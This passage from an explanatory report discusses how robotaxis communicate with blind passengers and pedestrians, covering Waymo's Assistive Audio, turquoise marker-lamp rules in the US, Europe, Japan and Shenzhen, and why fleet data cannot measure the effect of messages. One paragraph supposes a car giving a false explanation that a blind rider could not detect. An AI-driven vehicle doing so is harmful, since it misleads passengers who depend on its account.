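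Several blindness organisations, including LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired and the National Federation of the Blind of California, wrote to the CPUC in support of Waymo's 2026 expansion. Their letters are evidence that the service matters to their members, but not evidence of how well its messages work. Waymo works with LightHouse and the national federation on accessibility, so their views may not represent those of blind people who have never used the service.

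Assistive Audio appears to match what Ma and colleagues' participants wanted, since it is spoken and optional. But a blind passenger can feel the car slow down and can't see whether it is really yielding to a pedestrian. She has to trust the car's explanation, so a false one would be harder for her to detect than for the sighted people in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment.

### Rules on marking a car as automated

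The main proposal for marking automated cars is a turquoise lamp that is on whenever the car is driving itself. SAE recommends this colour, which hardly any other vehicle lights use. Different places have dealt with such signals differently:

- **United States:** Federal rules allow extra lamps that don't make the required ones less effective, but states can restrict their colours. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps for its Level 3 cars, in California only for testing at first.
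- **Europe, Japan and the United Nations:** European countries and Japan apply lighting rules from the UN's vehicle forum, which specify the lamps that cars may have. In 2023, those rules had no category for turquoise marker lamps. Japan's transport ministry has instead asked makers to put a sticker on the back of automated cars.
- **China:** A 2022 regulation in Shenzhen, where several robotaxi companies operate, requires automated cars to have an external light and to switch it on when they are driving themselves.

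None of these signals shows a pedestrian whether the car will stop. There was no agreed standard for such a signal in 2021, when Axios reported that Ford was trying to develop one. The CPUC's minimum requirements for a safety plan include educating passengers and helping them find their car, but not signaling to pedestrians.

The strongest argument for a marker lamp applies to privately owned cars. A police officer who sees a driver watching a film at the wheel needs to know whether the car is driving itself, and may not be able to tell from its appearance. A robotaxi's sensors, logo and empty driver's seat already show that it is driving itself, so a lamp would add little.

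The road tests give little reason to think a lamp would help pedestrians. Most people crossed much as usual in front of cars with hidden drivers, and the steady light in Braunschweig did not reassure pedestrians. Knowing that a car is automated could also make people too confident. Pedestrians who share some riders' view that robotaxis are cautious and law-abiding might step out in front of one more readily than in front of a human driver.

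A marker lamp could also attract people who want to obstruct or damage automated cars. Waymo's plan includes procedures for vandalism, but its cars are easy to recognise without a lamp, so the plan doesn't show how much a lamp would add to the risk.

### Why a fleet in service is hard to learn from

Researchers would need to compare otherwise identical cars with and without messages to measure what the messages do, and no operator appears to run such a comparison. Waymo also changes several things at once. Within a few months in 2026, the first public riders in the Ojai got a new vehicle, new screens, a new generation of driving technology and then a voice assistant. If their trust rose, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

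Comparing passengers who use Assistive Audio with those who don't wouldn't show whether the audio affects trust, because passengers choose the setting themselves. Someone who switches it on may be blind or nervous about the driving. Crash records wouldn't show whether pedestrians trust the messages on a car's roof either. A low injury rate may reflect careful driving, and would look much the same if every pedestrian ignored the messages.

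An operator could get a much better answer by switching the yielding icon off at random on half of its cars' approaches to crossings and comparing when pedestrians stepped out. The cars would brake the same way with or without the icon, and most cars don't have one, so the added risk should be small. Interviewers at the kerb could then ask people whether they had noticed the icon and what they thought it meant. The experiment would not show how people respond to a false signal.
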